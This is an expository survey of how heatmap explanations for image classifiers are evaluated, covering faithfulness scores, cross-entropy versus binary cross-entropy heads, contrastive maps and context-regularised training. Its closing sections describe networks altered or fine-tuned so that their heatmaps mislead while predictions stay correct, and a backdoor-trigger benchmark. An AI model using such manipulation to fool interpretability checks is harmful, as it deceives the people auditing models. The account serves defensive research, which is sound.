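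More stable methods tend to produce less compact maps. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation between stability and compactness is −0.69, based on the published scores. LIME's maps were the most compact and the least stable. RISE was among the more stable methods but had the least compact maps.

The correlation between two scores can also change sign from one network to another. On ResNet-50, methods with a high faithfulness estimate also tended to be stable, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but on PVT-v2 the correlation was −0.39. A user therefore can't treat stability as a substitute for faithfulness, even if the two agreed on a familiar network.

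The faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and the Friedman test gave $p = 0.57$. The scores for single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. If the true correlation were zero, 20 random trials would produce a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23, so nearly all the variation between photographs could be sampling noise. Each trial hides less than half a percent of the photograph, which may be too little to change the output much.

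Averaging over 1,000 photographs should reduce noise of this size to about 0.007, yet several averages are much further from zero. The methods may really differ, but in ways that reverse between networks, which the Friedman test would not detect. Some averages may also come from fewer photographs. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 photographs, and this would be very unlikely with 1,000. Nishankar and colleagues state that they used all 1,000 for every score.

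They also acknowledge that they ran the benchmark with one random seed and did not try other settings for the faithfulness correlation. With only eight networks, two methods must differ by 5.34 places in average rank, out of 11, before the follow-up test can distinguish them. The results are much stronger evidence of large failures than of which of two similar methods is better.

### Earlier tests of the scores

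Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed the distinction between reliability and validity from psychological testing in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. Nobody can check validity directly without knowing the correct heatmap, but a valid score must at least be reliable.

They scored four heatmap methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, using one convolutional network. To see whether a score ranked the methods the same way from photograph to photograph, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

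$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so $\alpha$ is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest $\alpha$ for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The method with the best average score may therefore not produce the best map for a particular photograph.

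Deleting pixels in the opposite order reversed the ranking of the methods. Input times gradient and SHAP did best when the most important pixels were deleted first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best when the least important were deleted first. Tomsett and colleagues traced part of this to the practice of filling deleted pixels with the average colour. This removes little information from flat areas, which favours maps that rank those areas last. Filling the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

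The photographs also affected the scores. Across photographs, the falls in the output for the two orders of deletion were positively correlated for all five methods, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. If the falls depended only on the map, the correlation would be negative, because a better map should increase one fall and reduce the other. The correlation is probably positive because the network's confidence drops easily for some photographs, whichever pixels are deleted.

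In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned reliability testing into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. They change the photograph or the network slightly and check that a score stays about the same, then make a disruptive change and check that the score responds. In their opening example, with digits pasted on photographic backgrounds, the plain gradient ranked first or last of three methods depending on which faithfulness score they used.

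A score needs to pass both checks. A score that always returned 0.5 would pass the first but fail the second, and pure noise would fail the first. Even a score that passed both could measure the wrong property. For example, a consistent measure of compactness might pass both without measuring faithfulness.

The benchmark by Klein and colleagues is larger, with 20 scores on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. They tested whether scores meant to measure the same quality agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The scores agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM).

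Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores and reporting the spread of ranks alongside the average. This protects against choosing one favourable score, but it doesn't remove an error that several scores share. Ranking also produces a first and a last place even when the differences are noise. When a score barely distinguished the methods, Klein and colleagues adjusted its settings before the ranking analysis. This makes the methods easier to separate but doesn't ensure that their order is correct.

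### Different properties or unreliable scores

The scores may disagree because they measure different properties. This must be partly true, since a correct explanation need not be both compact and stable. Even two sound measures of faithfulness can disagree when inputs interact. In the earlier example of $f = x_1x_2$, no heatmap could both predict the effect of removing each input alone and sum to the logit. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

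The other reading is that some scores are unreliable or invalid. Low correlations between scores can't settle the matter, because noise lowers them too. If two scores have a true correlation $r$, and each has a correlation $r_a$ or $r_b$ with a repeat of itself, the observed correlation will be about

$$r\sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

If two scores measured exactly the same property, but each correlated at only 0.4 with its own repeat, they would correlate with each other at about 0.4. Repeating every score with new random seeds and new photographs would show how much of the disagreement between scores could be due to noise.

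Control maps can test whether a score is valid. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so when one ranked first in one of Tomsett and colleagues' deletion tests, that was strong evidence that the test, with that fill, did not measure faithfulness. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 scores on nine heatmap methods and three dummy methods, including random maps. It found limitations in how the scores ranked the dummies, as well as groups of highly correlated scores. Agreement within such a group adds little evidence, because the scores may share a flaw.

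Testing the scores on models with known importances would be the clearest way to distinguish these interpretations. For the linear cow classifier, every sound faithfulness score should prefer the map that gives 1 to the cow and 4 to the grass, so any disagreement would mean that at least one score is faulty. Disagreement that appeared only after adding interactions between features could be legitimate.

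On the present evidence, the first reading explains most of the conflict between stability and compactness. The second explains much of the conflict among faithfulness scores, because changing the fill or the deletion order can alter a score even when the network and the property it is meant to measure stay the same.

These comparisons also don't account for how each classification head was trained, which could cause differences between networks. Nishankar and colleagues used public checkpoints from timm, a library of vision models, and do not state the training loss. Klein and colleagues list the learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and image augmentation for the image networks they trained, and Tomsett and colleagues describe a softmax output, weight decay and dropout, but neither paper names the loss. The eight networks in the 2026 benchmark may therefore differ in training loss as well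 as in architecture and size, which ranges from about 9 to 88 million parameters. The benchmark can't show how much each of these differences contributes to the changes in ranking.

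## Training the classification head with a different loss

To isolate the effect of the training loss, Gairola and colleagues froze a backbone and trained linear heads on its activations, some with cross-entropy (CE) and some with binary cross-entropy (BCE). In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, two models trained this way differ in about two million weights and share the other 23 million or so. The heads classified photographs about equally well, but their heatmaps differed greatly. With LRP on a DINO backbone, the localisation score in the grid pointing game was 52% for the CE head and 92% for the BCE head.

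### What the two losses reward

Both losses compare the logits $f_c$ with the correct answer, which $t_c$ encodes as 1 for the photograph's class and 0 for every other class. CE converts the logits to softmax probabilities $p_c$ and takes

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_c t_c \ln p_c$$

This is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. BCE instead passes each logit through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which gives a separate probability that each class is present:

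$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \ln \sigma(f_c) + (1-t_c)\ln\big(1-\sigma(f_c)\big)\Big]$$

The sigmoid probabilities don't have to add up to one. A head could give "goldfish" and "teapot" 90% each, or 1% each.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The losses for three sets of logits are:

| Logits | CE loss | BCE loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 2.13 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.41 | 7.07 |
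| 0, −1, −2 | 0.41 | 1.13 |

The gaps between the logits are the same in every row, and CE depends only on those gaps. BCE also depends on the overall level of the logits. Raising every logit by 3 makes the correct class slightly more certain, but it also makes two absent classes look present, so the BCE loss more than triples.

BCE is also a practical choice for ordinary classifiers. Gairola and colleagues cite 2021 work by Wightman and colleagues in which it performed well for image classification.

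### Many heads with the same probabilities

CE's indifference to the overall level leaves a linear head's weights partly undetermined. Add the same vector $u$ to the weight vector of every class. The logit $w_c \cdot a + b_c$ becomes $f_c + u \cdot a$, and softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{f_c + u\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{f_k + u\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{u\cdot a}\,e^{f_c}}{e^{u\cdot a}\sum_k e^{f_k}} = p_c$$

The factor $e^{u\cdot a}$ depends on the activations $a$, so it can differ between images, but it cancels because it is the same for every class within an image. Every choice of $u$ therefore gives a head with the same predictions and the same CE loss on every possible image.

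The shift does change the heatmaps. ResNet-50 averages its activations over a grid before the head, so each region of the image contributes separately to a logit, in proportion to $w_c \cdot a_r$, where $a_r$ is the region's activations. The shift adds $u \cdot a_r$ to each region's contribution, and this term does not cancel in the heatmaps.

Suppose an image has two regions. The region showing class A has features (1, 0), and the region showing class B has features (0, 1). Let each class's logit be the sum of the two regions' contributions. Head 1 has weights (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. Head 2 adds (0, 3) to both weight vectors.

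| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for A | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Weights for B | (0, 2) | (0, 5) |
| Logits for A and B | 2 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Softmax probability of A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contribution of A's region to A's logit | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of B's region to A's logit | 0 | 3 |
| Localisation score for A | 100% | 40% |

A's score falls to 40%, even though the two heads always classify a photograph the same way. B's score stays at 100% because this particular shift adds importance only to B's region.

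Unlike CE, BCE distinguishes the two heads. For a photograph containing only B's region, the logits for classes A and B are 0 and 2 under Head 1, and 3 and 5 under Head 2. The CE loss is 0.13 for both heads. The BCE loss is 0.82 for Head 1 and 3.06 for Head 2, mainly because Head 2 gives class A a sigmoid probability of 95% even though A is absent.

Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent heads of this kind on the same backbone and computed LRP heatmaps for the class "bighorn" with each. The localisation scores were 65.7% and 11.9%, even though a user could not have told the heads apart by their accuracy or softmax confidence.

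*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* had already pointed out in 2020 that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't require the gradients to have any recognisable structure, yet those of trained networks do. To explain this, the paper hypothesises that a classifier's logits implicitly define a probability model of the images in each class, and that the gradients look structured when this model is aligned with the real distribution of images.

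Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used the same property to build an attack. They took VGG19, an older convolutional network, summed all the activations in the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This left the probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps computed from them unchanged, but maps computed from the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog.

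Lerma and Lucas show only a few photographs, as a proof of concept, but their algebra applies to other images too. They also show that further training would not repair the altered network, because no error signal from the loss passes through the added connection. They introduced this shift deliberately but think one could conceivably arise by accident.

### What happened when the loss changed

The main experiment tested trained heads without any planted shift. Gairola and colleagues used backbones from supervised training, CLIP, and the self-supervised methods DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL. MoCov2 trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph among copies of other photographs, while BYOL uses only the matching pair.

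On ImageNet, the researchers scored the maps with the grid pointing game. For LRP on ResNet-50 backbones, the scores were:

| Backbone | CE head | BCE head | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | +40 |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | +18 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | +32 |

These effects are large given that the backbone is unchanged. On DINO, the share of positive importance in the wrong cells fell from 48% to 8%.

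Gairola and colleagues say that how the head is trained matters much more than how the backbone is pre-trained. These four rows only partly support that. With CE heads, the three self-supervised backbones scored within 4 points of one another, and changing the loss had a far larger effect. But DINO beat CLIP by 33 points with CE heads and by 41 with BCE heads, so the choice between those two backbones mattered as much as the loss did. BCE also widened the range among the self-supervised backbones from 4 points to 26.

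The B-cos heatmaps also improved, and the overall pattern held for vision transformers. BCE maps were more compact by the Gini index and had lower entropy, though neither score measures faithfulness. In the pixel-removal test, the BCE heads' predictions were more stable, which is a good result if the least important pixels are removed first.

Input times gradient and Grad-CAM did not show the same gain on conventional networks (those without B-cos layers). For input times gradient, a likely reason is noisy gradients. Its pixel-level maps also localised badly in the tests by Rao and colleagues, and a better head can do little about noise that arises in the layers below it. The result for Grad-CAM is harder to explain.

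The changes were also far smaller, and sometimes negative, on vision transformers scored with bounding boxes. The energy pointing game may be less sensitive to the problem because its penalty for importance that spreads to other classes is much smaller than the grid's.

Attention rollout is a useful control for transformers. It uses only the backbone's attention weights, so its map is identical under both heads. A difference between its CE and BCE scores could therefore come only from the scoring procedure, for example if the researchers selected different photographs for the two heads.

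### Whether training produces a shift

Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that shift-invariance explains why CE heads have poorly localised maps. Their bighorn example proves that bad equivalent heads exist, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training ends up at one. Part of the answer follows from the loss itself. The argument below is a derivation about how heads train, not a measurement of the heads in the experiment.

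For one photograph, the gradient of the CE loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - t_c)\,a$$

Both the probabilities and the targets add up to one, so summing over the classes gives

$$\sum_c \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial w_c} = \Big(\sum_c p_c - \sum_c t_c\Big)\,a = (1-1)\,a = 0$$

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient from the corresponding weights. These changes cancel across the classes, so the average weight vector

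$$\bar w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c$$

never moves from its initial value, where $C$ is the number of classes. That holds for any dataset, batch size or learning rate.

Adding $u$ to every class's weights shifts their average by $u$ and leaves the differences between classes unchanged. Training determines those differences, but the initial random weights determine the average, and so which member of the equivalent family the engineer gets.

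The initial average is usually small. If all the weights start at zero, it is exactly zero. If they start as independent random values centred on zero, the average over 1,000 classes is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3%, as long as the initial weight vector of one class, and the average over the 20 classes of VOC is about 22% as long. In the two-region example, the shift was one and a half times as long as the weight vectors it changed.

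Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at every step, makes the average smaller still. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived the effect as part of a general theory of symmetries in training. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the average follows

$$\bar w(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar w(0)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, it takes 100,000 steps for the average to shrink to 37% of its initial length. The formula contains nothing about the photographs or labels.

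Kunin and colleagues checked this on the final layer of a VGG-16 trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The sums of the weights over the classes followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Momentum carries part of each training step over into the next. When it is very strong, the sums can swing back and forth on the way to zero, and the theory predicted these swings too.

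A planted shift is permanent because the CE loss provides no signal to remove it, but the loss also provides no signal to create a shift. So although the ambiguity exists, plain gradient descent should rarely produce a head with a large harmful shift.

### Adam complicates the derivation

Gairola and colleagues trained their heads with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each weight by dividing a running average of its gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore take larger steps relative to their gradients. As a result, the steps need not add up to zero over the classes, even though the gradients still do.

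Suppose one weight in each of three classes has a gradient, −0.9 for the correct class and 0.6 and 0.3 for the others. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by 0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 times the learning rate, which adds up to zero. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight moves by the learning rate. The correct class's weight moves up and the other two move down, so the average weight across classes falls by a third of the learning rate. With 1,000 classes and one photograph, one weight moves up and 999 move down, and the average falls by almost the full learning rate.

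*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) describes the same effect in language models, where each word in the vocabulary has a vector much like a class's weight vector. The updates to these vectors sum to zero under plain stochastic gradient descent but not under Adam. The paper attributes this to Adam scaling each vector's update differently, and restores the zero sum by applying the average scaling to all of them.

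Adam could therefore have given the CE heads a real shift, and the first-step calculation suggests a downward one, which would improve the localisation scores. ResNet-50's final activations are never negative, so lowering the average weight lowers every region's contribution to every logit. In the earlier grid, the positive importances for "goldfish" were 6, 2, 1 and 1, with 6 in the correct cell. Subtracting 1 from every cell leaves 5, 1, 0 and 0, and raises the score from 60% to 83%.

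This calculation covers only the start of training. Over many steps, the scaling of the classes may even out, and the average could drift in other directions. The derivation doesn't show what happened in these particular heads, but because of it we can no longer presume that a CE head's average weight is arbitrary and probably large.

The Grad-CAM results also bear on whether a large shift spoils the CE maps. If it does, removing the shift should help Grad-CAM about as directly as any method, because with averaged activations and a linear head, Grad-CAM's importance for a region at the last layer is proportional to $w_c \cdot a_r$ with negative values set to zero, as in the two-region example. On conventional networks, however, BCE did not give Grad-CAM the gain it gave LRP. Grad-CAM may have had little room to improve because it already localised well with CE heads, but then those heads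 can't have had a large harmful shift.

Subtracting a trained CE head's average weight vector from every class's weights would test whether the shift is responsible. This cannot change the predictions. If LRP's score on DINO rises from 52% towards 92%, the shift caused the low score. If it stays near 52%, the cause must be the differences between the classes' weights, which the loss does control.

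### A head can be centred and still localise poorly

The differences between classes offer another explanation for the gap. Suppose A and B are two similar breeds of dog and C is a car, and each has its own feature. A head has these weights:

| Class | A's feature | B's feature | C's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| C | −6 | −6 | 12 |

Every column sums to zero, so the head has no shift. But in an image with one region for each class, A's logit receives 4 from its own region and 2 from the other dog's region, which gives a localisation score of 67%.

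CE does little to correct this. For a photograph showing only B, the logits are 2, 4 and −6, and softmax gives B a probability of 88%. BCE applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, which gives A a probability of 88% too, even though A is absent. To reduce that error, training with BCE has to lower A's logit for photographs of B. A negative weight on B's feature would do this and also remove the other dog from A's positive heatmap.

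Gairola and colleagues make the related point that BCE penalises positive shifts in the logits of absent classes and so favours class-specific features. This explanation doesn't require CE heads to have drifted to an arbitrary average. CE rewards a head for ranking the right class above the others, while BCE also rewards it for rejecting each wrong class, and only this rejection is much like what a grid tests.

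The head's biases weaken the pressure from BCE. Most classes are absent from most photographs, and a head can account for that by giving every class a strongly negative bias, which adds no importance to any region. With 1,000 equally common classes, a bias of −6.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.1% when the photograph provides no evidence. A contribution of 2 from the wrong dog then raises the probability to only 0.7%. This still increases the loss, particularly over a million training photographs, but by far less than in the example without a bias. A BCE head can therefore still have some positive importance in the wrong cells, as BYOL's score of 66% shows.

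The poor CE maps seem more likely to come from differences between the class weights than from an arbitrary shift. The centred-head test would show how much each contributes.

### Better localisation of a different model

A higher localisation score doesn't by itself mean that a heatmap is more faithful. In the two-region example, we can check both heads' maps for A by removing each region in turn.

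| Effect on A | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logit without A's region | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in the logit without B's region | 0 | 3 |
| Probability without A's region | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability without B's region | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Head 2's map gives 2 to A's region and 3 to B's region, which is exactly how much A's logit falls when each region is removed. The map that scores 40% is therefore as faithful to the logit it explains as the map that scores 100%. The 40% map misleads only someone who takes it as an explanation of the decision. B's region adds 3 to A's logit but 5 to B's, so it makes A less probable despite its positive importance.

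Explaining the probability would remove the ambiguity between equivalent heads. In their companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas describe inputs for which the probability's gradient gives a variable no importance while the logit's gradient gives it a great deal. They prefer probabilities because two models with equal outputs then get equal maps. But a probability close to 1 barely responds to small changes, so its gradient can be tiny even when the photograph contains plenty of evidence for the class.

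In localisation tests, whether it is better to explain probabilities or logits depends on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) adds a trigger to images, a small pattern that makes a network predict a chosen class, and tests whether heatmaps highlight it. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities. Methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied a lot, although logits helped them localise. The paper also notes that work on heatmaps often doesn't make clear which output it explains.

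The trained CE and BCE heads raise a further difficulty because they are different functions of the same activations. If the CE head's "goldfish" logit rises when a fire engine appears in the next cell, a faithful heatmap should highlight the fire engine, which lowers its score. The BCE head may ignore the fire engine, in which case its faithful heatmap scores higher. LRP would then describe both heads equally well, and the higher score would come from a better head.

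The removal results don't resolve this, because they compare two models as well as two maps. If a BCE head's predictions degrade less under deletion, its map may rank the pixels better, or the head may be more robust to missing pixels. Deleting pixels in the same random orders for both heads would measure that robustness. The output function also matters, because if deletion lowers all the logits by the same amount, softmax probabilities stay the same while sigmoid probabilities fall.

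A fairer comparison would measure the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues separately for each head. In a grid, a researcher could replace one cell at a time and compare the change in the logit with the heatmap's total importance for that cell. If the CE maps predicted these changes as well as the BCE maps did, the 40-point gap on DINO would reflect a difference between the heads. If the CE maps had larger errors relative to the size of the changes, BCE would have made the heatmap method more accurate, perhaps by reducing the positive and negative contributions that must cancel between the logit and the pixels.

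For an engineer still choosing a head, BCE is attractive under either outcome because it reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the model depend more on the object in question. It doesn't help someone who already uses a classifier with a CE head. They could train a BCE head on the same backbone and get a tidier heatmap, but the heatmap would explain the new head's logit, while the predictions would still come from the old head.

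## Explaining one class against another

Someone who already uses a classifier with a cross-entropy head can leave the head alone and explain a different quantity. Instead of the logit for one class, they explain the difference between two logits, such as "goldfish" minus "teapot". Anything that the head adds to both logits then cancels. With a linear head, region $r$ of the image contributes

$$(w_A + u)\cdot a_r - (w_B + u)\cdot a_r = (w_A - w_B)\cdot a_r$$

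to the difference, whatever the shared vector $u$ is.

In the earlier pair of equivalent heads, the second head adds (0, 3) to the weights of both classes. The region showing class A has features (1, 0), and the region showing class B has features (0, 1).

| | Original head | Shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for A | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Weights for B | (0, 2) | (0, 5) |
| Weights for A minus weights for B | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
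| Contribution of A's region to the difference | +2 | +2 |
| Contribution of B's region to the difference | −2 | −2 |

The plain logit maps for A gave B's region a score of 0 with one head and 3 with the other. The contrastive maps are identical for the two heads, and both treat B's region as evidence against A. They also explain a quantity that the probabilities determine, since $f_A - f_B = \ln(p_A/p_B)$.

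### Contrast with the average class

With 1,000 classes, a user would have 999 contrastive maps to choose from for each prediction. One way to get a single map is to subtract the average logit:

$$f_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k f_k = (w_c - \bar w)\cdot a + (b_c - \bar b)$$

If the average weight vector $\bar w$ is zero, the weights on the right are just $w_c$, so subtracting the average changes nothing and the plain logit's heatmap already contrasts class $c$ with the average class. Plain gradient descent leaves $\bar w$ at its initial value and weight decay shrinks it, so many ordinary networks should be close to this case.

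Two sets of results support that expectation. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) fine-tuned a VGG-16 on 200 bird species, using momentum and weight decay. The network's Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same whether or not the average was subtracted. Eriksson et al. attribute this similarity to the tiny factor that scales each competing class. But if every logit contained the same large pattern, their average would contain it in full, however small the individual factors. The similarity therefore suggests that this network had little shift to remove.

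In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) report the same match for a version of Grad-CAM that subtracts the mean of the other logits. They tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but not the heads that Gairola and colleagues trained with Adam, so the cause of those heads' poor localisation remains open.

### What a contrast of zero means

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) develops ContrastiveCAMs, which apply the subtraction to HiResCAM. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies the gradient and the activation cell by cell before summing over the channels. With a linear head and no bias, the cells of the HiResCAM map $A_k$ sum exactly to the logit for class $k$.

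Setpal and Liu show that the softmax redundancy behind the equivalent heads leaves even more freedom in the maps. Adding the same grid of numbers $M$ to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The logits have one shared number that can change without affecting the probabilities, but 7 by 7 maps have 49. If the numbers in $M$ add up to zero, adding $M$ can move importance from one side of the photograph to the other without changing any logit.

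A ContrastiveCAM is the difference between two maps, $C_{k,k'} = A_k - A_{k'}$, so $M$ cancels. The full set of these differences for class $k$ determines its probability:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp\big(-\sum_r C_{k,k',r}\big)}$$

Setpal and Liu conclude that a cell with zero contrast between class $k$ and every other class does not influence the prediction. This is correct for the cells of the last grid, because such a cell adds the same amount to every logit, so removing its contribution leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also apply the conclusion to the matching region of the photograph, which doesn't follow. Each cell's activations depend on pixels well outside its own region, so pixels under a zero-contrast cell can still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

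A zero is even less informative when a class is contrasted with the average, because the cell can still affect that class's probability. Suppose a cell adds 1 to the logit for class A, 2 to B and 0 to C. The average is 1, so A's contrast with the average is zero. If all three logits are 3 with the cell present, removing it lowers A's probability from 33% to 24%.

### Training a network on its contrastive maps

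Setpal and Liu designed the maps for use in training, to make networks rely less on backgrounds. Their loss needs a mask that separates the object from its context in each training photograph, which a segmentation model can supply. For a photograph of class $t$, the loss is

$$L = \ln \sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{object}} C_{t,k,r} + \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{context}} |C_{t,k,r}|\Big)$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form, but with $-C_{t,k,r}$ in the context as well. Suppose there are two classes, and the object contributes 1 and the context contributes 3 in favour of the correct one. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.02, and the new loss is 2.13. If the context's contribution falls to zero, both losses become 0.31. Using the background therefore lowers the cross-entropy loss but raises the new loss.

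The table compares ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned with each loss, except for the ImageNet-BG cross-entropy network, which used public weights. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear only by water and landbirds only on land, and the shifted test images swap the backgrounds. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in new surroundings, and ImageNet-BG contains ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds. The context share is the fraction of absolute importance that the average ContrastiveCAM assigns to areas outside the object.

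| Test set | Context share, cross-entropy | Context share, new loss | Shifted accuracy, cross-entropy | Shifted accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46% | 13% | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 45% | 15% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet-BG | 32% | 15% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

The falls in context share mostly confirm that the training worked, since the loss penalises almost the same quantity. The gains in accuracy are better evidence because they don't depend on any heatmap. In a further test, Setpal and Liu used a grey mask to cover the object in photographs from classes with strongly associated backgrounds. The cross-entropy network still chose the right class 82% of the time, while the network trained on the new loss did so 50% of the time. But the new loss reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 4.3 percentage points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on ImageNet.

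The subtraction can't account for the largest gain, which is on Waterbirds. That dataset has two classes, and explaining the single output of a two-class network already contrasts one class with the other. GALS, an earlier method that trains on Grad-CAM maps, therefore had equivalent maps on Waterbirds but reached only 54%. The difference must come from how the loss uses the maps.

Contrast matters more when there are many classes. Cross-entropy alone doesn't encourage a shared shift, where the network adds the same pattern to every class's map. A penalty on background importance does, because the shift can reduce the penalty without making the network rely less on the background. Setpal and Liu show photographs where this may have happened in a network trained with GALS. Its plain maps highlighted the object, but it predicted the class that usually went with the background, and the ContrastiveCAMs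 assigned most of the importance to the background. Setpal and Liu suspect that shared shifts are why some earlier methods did no better than cross-entropy on harder datasets.

### A second head for the heatmaps

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) keeps the softmax head for predictions and adds a second head for heatmaps to correct two distortions. In additive logit shift, a shared addition to the weights brightens irrelevant regions. In sign collapse, a shared subtraction turns positive weights negative, so regions that support the class disappear from the map.

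Subtracting (3, 0) from both classes of the original two-class head changes A's weights to (−1, 0) and B's to (−3, 2). The probabilities are unchanged, but A's region now contributes −1 to A's logit, so a method that sets negative values to zero would produce a blank map for A. The difference between the weight vectors is still (2, −2), so contrasting the classes corrects both distortions, which have the same cause.

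Their dual-branch method works as follows:

1. Copy the structure of the classification head into a new branch with fresh weights.
2. Freeze the backbone and the original head.
3. Train the new branch with binary cross-entropy, giving the one correct class as much total weight as all the wrong classes together.
4. Use the original head to choose the class and the new branch to compute its heatmap, with negative channel weights set to zero.

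Oh and Noh tested localisation on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest part of each map. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the overlap between this box and the true one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, uses the head's weights directly.

| Network and method | Original head | New branch, all weights | New branch, negative weights set to zero |
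|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.8 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

The new branch localised worse than the original head in three of the four cases when it kept all its weights. CAM improved only after Oh and Noh removed the negative weights. This is awkward for a method meant to restore the meaning of signs, and it doesn't show how much the original head would have gained from the same step. The new loss succeeded most clearly with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, which gained 8 points before any weights were removed. Even that gain depended on the class weighting in step 3, without which the score fell to 12.5.

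Oh and Noh also multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured the fall in the class score. For CAM on a ResNet-50 that classified cars, the average fall was 49% with the original maps and 4% with the new ones. This measure favours broad maps, because a map equal to 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and causes no fall. But such a map could not raise the score either, and the new maps raised it for 41% of photographs, compared with 4% for the original maps.

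A larger problem is that the new branch, like any new head trained beside an existing one, does not make the predictions. A contrastive map avoids this problem because it uses the weights of the head that does.

### Networks altered to mislead

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, by Srinivas and Fleuret, describes an attack that adds the same function of the image to every logit. This distorts removal tests as well as gradient maps. When a test records the fall in a logit, the result includes any change in the added function, so the paper recommends recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

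Explaining the loss removes the shared function, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, but the gradient can still change a lot when the loss barely does. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10.

Piland and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks for one epoch to keep classifying correctly while producing heatmaps that highlighted the edges of every photograph. The target heatmap marked 28 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid. This gave it about the same entropy as maps from some ordinary networks, which made it harder to recognise as a fake. They report that the mean contrast resisted this manipulation significantly better than Grad-CAM. The mean contrast would also remove the top-left pattern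 that Lerma and Lucas planted in VGG19, because that pattern was the same for every class.

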